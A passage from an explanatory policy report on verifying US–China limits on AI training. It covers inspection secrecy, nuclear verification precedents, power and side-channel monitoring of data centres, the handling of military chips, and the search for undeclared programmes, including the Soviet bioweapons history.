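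AI makes it harder to assure a state that inspections will not expose its secrets, because what can be learned from a set of records depends on who analyses them. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing network is, especially if analysts combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and records of electricity use. A state also has to allow for what future AI systems may find in data it hands over today.

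Daley expects a feedback loop. Fear of spying leads the host to release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can recover some of the lost certainty, but it also lets an inspector infer more about everything else.

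In the worked example, suppose AI doubles the chance of catching a breach at any given level of access, but triples the value of the secrets that the access exposes. For a purely commercial site, the rival now needs a τ of only 0.15, but the host will accept no more than 0.13, so an agreement that was possible with the older, weaker tools is now impossible. If the value of the exposed secrets had only doubled, an agreement would still be possible. The result therefore depends on whether AI improves monitoring or spying more, and nobody has measured this for AI data centres.

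Daley proposes separating evidence of compliance from all other information, which he calls "filterability". Inspectors would receive an answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, and as little else as possible. Before a method was adopted, experts would test what an adversary could learn by repeating questions or combining the answers with other data. The host could check what inspectors had collected and kept.

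The sensor used under the INF Treaty did something similar, but it only had to distinguish one type of missile from another. A prohibited training run and a permitted one can use the same chips, so a monitor has to learn something about the computation. Engineers are working on ways to limit what that reveals, but Daley considers none of them proven to withstand a hostile state. Filtering the official records also cannot limit what a rival learns from its spies.

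Daley also recommends joint technical tests before governments commit themselves to fixed positions. Scientists from different countries spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting unofficially. The scheme depends on both sides wanting warning of each other's progress. A state that expected a small lead to give it lasting dominance would have little reason to take part.

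### The Chinese objection and the American reply

Chinese officials argue that transparency harms the weaker side more. Inspections that revealed the positions of 20 hidden launchers would expose 40 per cent of a force of 50, but only 4 per cent of a force of 500. According to UTS (2025), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang traces this view to China having been the weaker party in its nuclear relationships since it acquired the bomb in 1964.

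At a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China objected to giving all nuclear-weapon states the same transparency obligations and a standard reporting form (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues*, 2025). It argued that these would "only reinforce the strategic advantages of some countries" and undermine the security of others. In May 2026 the Chinese Delegation (2026) told the treaty's review conference that transparency should be voluntary and must not compromise national security.

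In 2025, according to the Chinese statement, the US representative replied that Washington had disclosed its number of nuclear weapons twice in four years. The Chinese delegate answered that China did not have more than 5,000 to display.

Earlier agreements partly support the American side. In 2000, members of the treaty called for the nuclear-weapon states to be more transparent about their capabilities, and in 2010 they encouraged those states to adopt a standard reporting form (VCDNP, 2026). Neither text exempts states with smaller arsenals, but the 2010 text does not require any state to use the form.

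The United States has itself refused inspections when its secrets were at stake. In 1951 the CIA warned that thorough inspections would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could create "an unacceptable risk", because they might expose American military and civilian space technology. The United States was ahead in many of these technologies, so the stronger side can also have reason to avoid inspection.

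China has regarded many measures to reduce nuclear risks as a threat to its ability to retaliate after an attack, but this view may also change as its arsenal grows. Wu now thinks greater confidence in its forces might allow China to accept some of these measures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*.

China and the United States could both have reason to refuse AI inspections. Dodge and Hochberg judge that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. If they are right, inspections could show American officials exactly how far behind China's military is and which shortages hold it back, much as the British Admiralty feared in 1932. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre could learn methods that would help China catch up. Because the same inspection rules would expose different secrets on each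 side, applying them equally would not ensure that both countries faced the same risk.

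## Verifying declared data centres without reading their contents

Since the 1990s, nuclear weapons scientists have worked on ways for inspectors to answer one agreed question about a secret object without learning anything else. Engineers now hope to do the same for data centres, including those that run classified work.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

A detailed measurement of the radiation from a sealed container could confirm to inspectors that it holds a warhead, but would also reveal what the warhead is made of and how it is built. An information barrier is a simple computer between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the full measurement and shows only whether the container holds a warhead, for example with a green or red light.

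Inspectors may check whether a declared warhead has certain attributes, such as more than an agreed mass of plutonium. A lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon could pass that test. A stricter method compares the object's radiation with a template recorded from a reference warhead. But the host might supply a fake reference, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes proving the reference authentic as the hard problem.

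The host worries that the inspection equipment will store or transmit the secret, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a pass every time.

In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an information barrier working on a real weapon component. Two years later the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ended a six-year project on inspections using such barriers without putting them into practice. Britain and Norway later built a barrier of their own, and in 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a weapon, using a radioactive cobalt source in its place.

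A zero-knowledge test removes the need for a computer that handles the secret. The term comes from cryptography and means proving a statement without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version for warheads in 2014. The host secretly preloads a set of detectors with counts, then fires neutrons through the object at them. If a genuine warhead adds 300 counts at one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design, while a fake leaves some detectors with visibly different totals.

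The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of getting through one round but only a 3 per cent chance of getting through five.

A Princeton team tried a zero-knowledge test in 2016 on small blocks of aluminium and steel. No treaty has yet used such a test, or an information barrier, on warheads. Data centres pose another difficulty because their work can change every minute, while a warhead stays the same for years.

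### Ten thousand chips, a fifth of them military

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of a known data centre into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work was what the host said it was, and that the chips did no other work.

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, of which 8,000 serve commercial customers and 2,000 serve a classified military programme. An agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the United States once used for compulsory reporting. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching that limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days. This would take all 10,000 chips about 290 days, or the military chips alone about four years.

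An agreement might have to cover military chips too. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals on the pessimistic assumption that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may still need to regulate it in detail.

A US-Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Examples would be, respectively, visits by inspectors, records that a computer can check and monitoring devices built into a data centre. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop equipment that both trust.

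### Chip counts and power readings

Counting chips is the simplest method. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, states could start doing this immediately if they allowed the visits. In future, inspectors might check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

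From the count, inspectors can tell how much computing the site could do, but not what it is doing. They can estimate the amount of work from electricity use, since every operation takes energy. The estimate is poor because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip, depending mainly on the number format. A host can do its declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and use the saved energy for hidden work.

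Even if inspectors had confirmed the number format of the declared work, in the worst case they could not use a power meter to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This theoretical ceiling can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the capacity. Re-running the declared work to measure its expected energy use lowers the ceiling to 0.34, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip lower it to 0.059. Both reductions depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors cannot yet reliably observe.

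Nobody has worked out the ceiling for a whole data centre. If the single-chip figures carried over, a ceiling of 0.34 would leave room for the work of about 2,700 chips in the commercial part alone, more than the entire military programme. Even a ceiling of 0.059 would leave room for the work of about 470.

### Recognising training from coarse signals

If inspectors can tell what kind of work the chips did, they may not need to know exactly how much. Training repeatedly updates a model's weights, which shows in a chip's power use, while inference leaves the weights unchanged. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work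 with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. When trained on examples of the other disguises, the software detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes small updates into a stream of inference, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

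A cheaper method reads the counters already built into the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without access to code, weights or data. Accuracy was about 98 per cent overall, but only 43 per cent against the most effective disguise. The host's own software reads these counters, so a dishonest host could invent readings or replay old ones.

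Both methods look for training, whereas Kimpson recorded permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on every chip in the 10,000-chip data centre would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but the rate would have to be far lower for inspectors to investigate every alarm.

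The recordings of permitted work serve the same purpose as a warhead template and have the same weakness. When Kimpson added training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, making up about 5 per cent of the total, the monitor missed the best-disguised training completely, and no unusual alarms showed that something was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the host make the recordings and later test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

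Using this method on the 2,000 military chips would mean letting foreigners record the electrical signature of every kind of classified work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar signals to recover the structure and weights of models. Their results suggest that slower measurement could partly reduce this risk, because the software worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements. A slow probe would probably leak less, and an information barrier could reduce its output to a yes or no.

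A meter on the whole building's power supply is less intrusive still. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for the rhythm in power use as thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, about once a second. In their simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training within five minutes. Training with the best disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs, but a small training experiment suggested that it would need 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

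These results come from simulated data. A real host might have batteries that smooth the load, possibly for innocent reasons. In the mixed data centre, readings from a single meter could not show whether a training rhythm came from the commercial or the military chips, so each part would need its own supply and meter. The rhythm also does not show whether a run is above or below the limit.

### Watching the network

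Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, but almost all of it stays inside the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that external traffic is modest and intermittent, and that a host can easily disguise or remove it. Spies watching the cables outside would therefore learn little about training.

Baker and colleagues discuss putting taps on the cables between the chips to compare the data with the declared work. Everything valuable passes through these cables, including updates to the weights, so both sides would have to examine the taps thoroughly. A related design attaches a secure processor to each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

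*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which taps on every cable leaving the data centre calculate hashes of all the traffic without showing anyone the data. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the host to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. This is meant to stop the host from secretly exporting the results of undeclared work. A gateway also removes messages that a host might hide in the timing of the traffic or in its address labels. The design uses simple optical splitters, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other side might have manipulated. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the system has so far only been designed.

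Limiting the speed of the connections would be cruder but simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Text from a finished model could still get through, but the much larger updates that chips exchange in training could not. In the mixed data centre, the military chips would form 16 such groups. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the software.

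### Re-running samples in a jointly trusted data centre

In the most precise method, inspectors check the host's records by having some of the work repeated. During normal operation, the host saves the code, the data and the weights before and after each block of work, and gives the inspectors a hash of each record. Later, the inspectors choose some blocks at random. The host sends the records for those blocks to a small data centre that both sides trust, where a computer checks that they match the hashes and reruns the blocks. The inspectors learn only whether the results agree and whether the work complied with the rule.

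Inspectors need to re-run only a modest number of records to detect false ones. If a share f of the records is false and the inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they need 29 samples if a tenth of the records are false, and 299 if one in a hundred is. These numbers barely depend on the total number of records.

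The repeated results will not match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) develops a similar method for commercial customers who want to check their AI provider, and it accepts differences within a set tolerance. It is harder to detect code and data designed to deceive anyone who re-runs only part of the computation, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

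Re-running also cannot find work that the host never recorded. To detect it, inspectors have to add up the verified work and compare the total with what the chips could have done in the same period. They do not need to explain every hour. In one year the military chips provide 730,000 chip-days, about a quarter of what a forbidden run requires. If inspectors could account for all the commercial chips, and the military chips were cut off from other sites, they could rule out a violation that year without knowing anything about the military work.

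The host must trust the shared data centre not to leak the records, and the inspectors must trust it to report accurately. Harack and colleagues propose building such a facility, along with special-purpose monitoring hardware for ordinary data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Chips with built-in security features could do some of the checking on site, but then China would have to trust American chips, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

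The general approach has some support in China. The Tsinghua University researcher Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is too optimistic for whole data centres. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite work in which a "hollow" model passed a cryptographic test of inference with little computation. Even a perfect proof that one job ran correctly would not show what the other chips were doing.

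### From prototypes to usable tools

| Method | What it measures | What it reveals | Who must trust the equipment | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Number and type of chips | Total capacity | Both sides, for the cameras | Usable now, with visits |
| Power totals | Energy used | How busy the site is | Inspectors, for the meter | Measured on single chips |
| Signal classification | Patterns in current or chip counters | Kind of work, and perhaps details of the model | Inspectors, and the host if the probe is fast | Single-chip tests and simulations |
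| Network taps | Data on the cables | Amount and timing; contents if the tap leaks | Both sides | Designs and an early pilot |
| Re-running samples | Whether records are true | A yes or no; everything in the sample if the site leaks | Both sides | Pilot on one rack |

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the technical methods until much more research is done. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need much less preparation, but they would probably work worst in military programmes, where an employee who described the work to foreign inspectors might go to prison.

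On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development through international coordination. The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories and recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The letter is good evidence that many people who build the models want better tools, but it does not show that any military would allow those tools into its facilities.

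Some pilots are under way, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering company that makes such equipment, so it has an interest in its success. Its pilot combines network taps with re-running samples on one rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has connected monitoring devices to racks of Nvidia H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures too, so its results should be more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

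### Four ways to treat the military part

Negotiators could handle the 2,000 military chips in several ways:

| Arrangement | What a violator could still do | What the host would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt them | Train there, and move more chips into the exempt part | That the military part exists, and perhaps its rough size |
| Cap their number | Train within the cap, or link the capped parts of several sites | How many chips the military has, and of what type |
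| Monitor only the outer boundary | Train inside it, or retrain finished models | When the military is busy and how much data it exchanges |
| Include them under managed access | Exploit faulty equipment or the right to withhold records | Answers to agreed questions, and far more if the equipment leaks |

A full exemption is the easiest option for the military to accept, but it lets the host decide which chips are military. If the host reclassified another 3,000 chips as military, a forbidden run in the exempt part would take 19 months instead of four years, and the inspectors would have no agreed right to object. The exemption might not keep the military part completely secret either, because inspectors who knew the electricity use of the whole building and of the commercial part could work out the military part's use by subtraction.

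A cap prevents the exempt part from growing if inspectors can count the chips. It would have to limit processing power as well as the number of chips, since newer chips are faster. A rival would learn roughly how many copies of a model the military could run there in a war. The cap also has to apply to the whole country. Four sites like this one, each with 2,000 exempt chips, could complete a forbidden training run in just under a year if the connections between them were good enough. Harack and colleagues assume that training across several sites will become possible with little loss of efficiency.

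Monitoring the boundary addresses this problem. Inspectors would meter the military part's power supply and limit the data rate of the cables leaving it, so that its chips could not be used for training elsewhere. They would not see the programs or data inside. But a sudden rise in power use could warn a rival that an operation was about to begin. The host could reduce this risk by releasing the readings several months late. The delay would matter little for a training run that takes four years, but it would make the readings useless against shorter runs.

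Managed access means inspection under rules that let the host shield unrelated secrets. The military would record its computing work and let inspectors choose samples to re-run. The weights of any models trained on classified documents would have to go into a data centre that the rival had helped to build or inspect. No military is likely to agree to this soon unless it can withhold some samples. Inspectors could treat any withheld work as possible training. If the military withheld a tenth of its work, that would be 73,000 chip-days a year, or 2.5 per cent of a forbidden training run, so inspectors could tolerate some refusals.

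With a limit as high as 10²⁶ operations, a cap combined with boundary monitoring seems the best compromise, because it reveals little and leaves the military too few chips to exceed the limit within several years. The same chips could reach a limit of 10²⁴ in about two weeks, so inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Better algorithms could make a lower limit necessary, since they let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

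### Why military use is harder to check than training

All these methods work best against large training runs, which keep thousands of chips working together for months. Such a run has a recognisable rhythm and a total size that inspectors can compare with a limit. Retraining a finished model on secret documents is too small to stand out in this way.

The use of a finished model has no comparable threshold. Chips used to plan deliveries and chips used to select targets may run the same model, draw similar power and send similar amounts of text. Re-running a sample could confirm that a particular model gave a particular answer, but it would not show whether an officer read the answer, questioned it or simply approved it.

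Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in November that neither side had explained how it would work. Even a complete record of everything the 2,000 military chips had calculated would not show whether the rule had been kept.

Inspectors would also have to know about every copy of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights in a closely monitored data centre that is secure enough to stop anyone taking them out. That would be hard to reconcile with military needs, because armed forces want models that still work on a ship or at a remote base when the connection fails.

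Negotiators could turn some rules on how a model is used into claims about the model itself. Amodo's example is proving that the chips run a specific model that has passed certain tests. Inspectors could compare the hashes of the weights in use and the weights tested. A military that retrained the model would then have to repeat the tests, but it could keep the model's missions secret.

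## Finding programmes that were never declared

Monitors inside a declared data centre cannot detect violations elsewhere. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme in violation of the 1972 convention banning such weapons, even though it had special responsibility for the convention along with the United States and Britain. It expanded the programme around the time the convention was agreed, and was still running it when the country broke up in 1991.

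### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said about 70,000 scientists and technicians had worked on it, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some 40,000 people worked for Biopreparat, its civilian branch, though only about 9,000 were scientists or engineers. Another 15,000 worked at five military institutes, and about 10,000 scientists under the agriculture ministry developed weapons against crops and livestock.

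Biopreparat was the main cover for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that it looked like part of the country's large civilian biotechnology industry, which made medicines and food supplements, but secretly reported to the military's General Staff. Within the state, the programme was kept even more secret than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal under international law. Researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about military strategy between 1990 and 1993, and the two volumes that resulted do not contain the word "biological".

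The Soviet authorities told their biological weapons scientists that the United States also had a secret programme. But President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists had watched the destruction of the weapons. A Soviet delegation toured former American facilities in 1972, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth but may not have passed it on. The Americans had been unusually open, but Soviet officials got their information from agencies that routinely exaggerated American threats.

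Western intelligence suspected for decades that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme. In 1959 an American spy plane flew over Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, the main Soviet site for open-air tests. But a 1965 CIA study suggested that there might be no such programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* This was partly because people seemed to be living downwind of the site, and partly because the CIA had so little information about biological weapons compared with nuclear and chemical ones. The analysts mistakenly took missing evidence as a sign that there might be no programme, the opposite of the US Air Force's mistake during the missile gap, when it took missing evidence as a sign of hidden missiles.

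An accidental release of anthrax from a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 increased the suspicion, but the decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He was the first defector from Biopreparat, which had existed for more than 15 years.

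### Why the visits of the 1990s settled little

American and British leaders confronted the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, with Pasechnik's information, and he agreed to let experts from the two countries visit Biopreparat sites. Negotiations over the conditions gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the experts toured four institutes in January 1991, officials at one closed off the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine. Technical staff at another admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later confirmed the deception.

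In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and in September Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. On four more visits in 1993 and 1994, the teams saw large production plants in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germs in the air and space for weapon-filling machines. They found no conclusive proof of a continuing programme, because all the sites could also have served peaceful purposes. The Russians kept the visitors out of suspicious buildings next door by defining each site by its legal boundaries, and the military institutes remained closed.

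Russia demanded visits in return. The American drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the convention. By then the visits had long ended, and a Russian letter of April 1996 had gone unanswered. Since Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia's official position has been that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

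The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, but without him the teams would not have known which institutes to visit or which explanations to doubt. Inspectors looking for an undeclared AI programme would face a similar problem, because the same chips and buildings can serve a bank, a film studio or an army.

### Accounting for chips

AI chips are much harder to make in secret than germs. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because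 a state may be able to spread one training run over several smaller sites.

A register of new chips would not locate those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and the others belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to around a million, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

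Governments could also use customs records and company accounts, but these can be wrong about the final user. The PLA has requested American chips that China is not allowed to buy, which suggests that some buyers expect to get around the export rules. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

### Heat, electricity and buildings

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites in the sample, the exact limit is uncertain. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like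 that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

Electricity records can help because data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, which may withhold or falsify them.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively concealed them, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could put enough computing under the sea to train a frontier model.

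A state might do better to disguise the purpose of a visible building, as Biopreparat did. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Searches also produce false alarms. In the late 1990s American intelligence wrongly concluded that an underground site at Kumchang-ni in North Korea was part of a nuclear programme. After negotiations, North Korea let American inspectors in twice, and they found nothing wrong. An AI agreement would need a similar way to clear innocent sites, especially if analysts had hundreds of suspicious buildings to check.

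### Whistleblowers, spies and 25 other mechanisms

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are obeying a ban on certain AI research. Scher groups them by target and sorts each group by priority, weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as loss of privacy. The ranking is informal, and Scher does not compare mechanisms across groups.

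| Target | Number | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations most able to break the rules | 12 | Reviewing code with AI | Controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training for new methods | Running only approved models |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secure |

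Eight of the methods Scher lists are aimed at covert projects. In order, they are whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known organisations, intelligence gathering to find unknown ones, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, orders from national leaders to comply, lie detection and sting operations. The leaders' orders do not verify anything, but Scher includes them because they make violations less likely.

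Spies and financial investigators can look for purchases, chip rentals and unusual hiring. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an intelligence service could notice if many of them moved to an obscure employer. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides precedents for interviews and searches. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no state has ever done so.

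Scher suggests offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum for their families and financial rewards. The rewards are modelled on an American scheme against financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Biopreparat shows the risk of relying on such offers alone. It employed tens of thousands of people for years without a single known defection, though few of them could leave the country, and a secret AI project might need only a few hundred people.

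Secrecy rules make the problem worse. A technician at a classified data centre expects not to know what the centre is for, and may have no idea that the government failed to declare it. Even a technician who knows may believe, as Soviet scientists did, that the other side is cheating too. This is a reason to give leaders' orders to report such work more weight than the low ranking of those orders suggests. If a president publicly ordered all staff to report undeclared AI work, those who did so could at least argue that they were obeying the state.

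Some mechanisms for monitoring declared sites can also expose a hidden project. A team that develops a new training method in secret may want to use it on a large declared cluster, where inspectors reviewing the code could notice that the method is unpublished. An unexplained jump in a model's abilities would be another clue, if outsiders could test the model.

### What 100,000 missing chips could do

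Suppose that 100,000 chips disappear from the register and that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so together the chips could perform

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of that year. The missing chips could perform that many operations in less than five months, though the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger. These chips would make up only 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, so a register that was 99 per cent complete could omit them all.

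Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Four proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One of them also has a limit of 10²³ for further training of a finished model. At the same speed per chip, hidden clusters would reach these limits in the following times:

| Limit in operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
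|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, a state that wants to exceed it needs a cluster large enough to show up in satellite images, unless the state works hard to hide the cluster. If the limit is 10²⁴, a state could break the agreement within a month at a site with the cooling equipment of a supermarket. Undeclared programmes would become harder to find each time better algorithms forced negotiators to lower the limit.

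### Combining imperfect methods

No single method has to be reliable if a state uses several. Suppose that satellites have a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, chip records a 40 per cent chance and human sources a 50 per cent chance. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21,

so together they find the cluster 79 per cent of the time.

It is a strong assumption that the three methods work independently, because one good disguise can defeat several of them. For example, 30 per cent of hidden projects might have a civilian cover story that satellite analysts, auditors and the project's own staff all accept. To keep the same average success rates, the three methods would then have to find 43, 57 and 71 per cent of the other projects. Together they would find 93 per cent of those, but only 65 per cent of all projects. In the worst case,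 satellites and records find only projects that human sources would have found anyway, and the total is 50 per cent.

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six "largely independent" layers of verification. Against a covert military project, these three may overlap a good deal because they all depend on the same small group of people. A security service that keeps those people loyal and isolated weakens all three layers.

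Searching for longer may not help much either, because a disguise that works in the first year will often work in the second. Biopreparat's worked for well over a decade. A project's chance of surviving two years of searching is therefore higher than the 4 per cent it would be if each year brought an independent 79 per cent chance of detection.

### Copying a model instead of training one

All these methods are weaker if the secret programme starts with a finished model. A state can download an open model or steal the weights of a closed one, and Scher doubts that company security would keep out a well-resourced government. Retraining the copy might take 10²³ operations, which 100 chips could complete in about a month. A cluster that small would not show up in satellite images, or in a chip register that is missing a million chips.

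Running a stolen copy of a model may not take many chips either, so inspectors would have to look for evidence of the theft, people who knew about the project, or the effects of the model's use. An AI-assisted cyberattack might reveal that a state had a capable model, but not whether the state had trained, bought or stolen it.

A few weeks of retraining probably could not put a copied model far ahead of every other model in general ability, which at least limits the surprise.

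This reassurance weakens as models get better at AI research. Scher cites a study that found developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team would still need more chips to confirm the best ones. But copies of a capable model could take over the work of human researchers, leaving fewer people who might reveal the programme. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, especially if such models exist before governments reach an agreement.

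### Deterrence by sabotage

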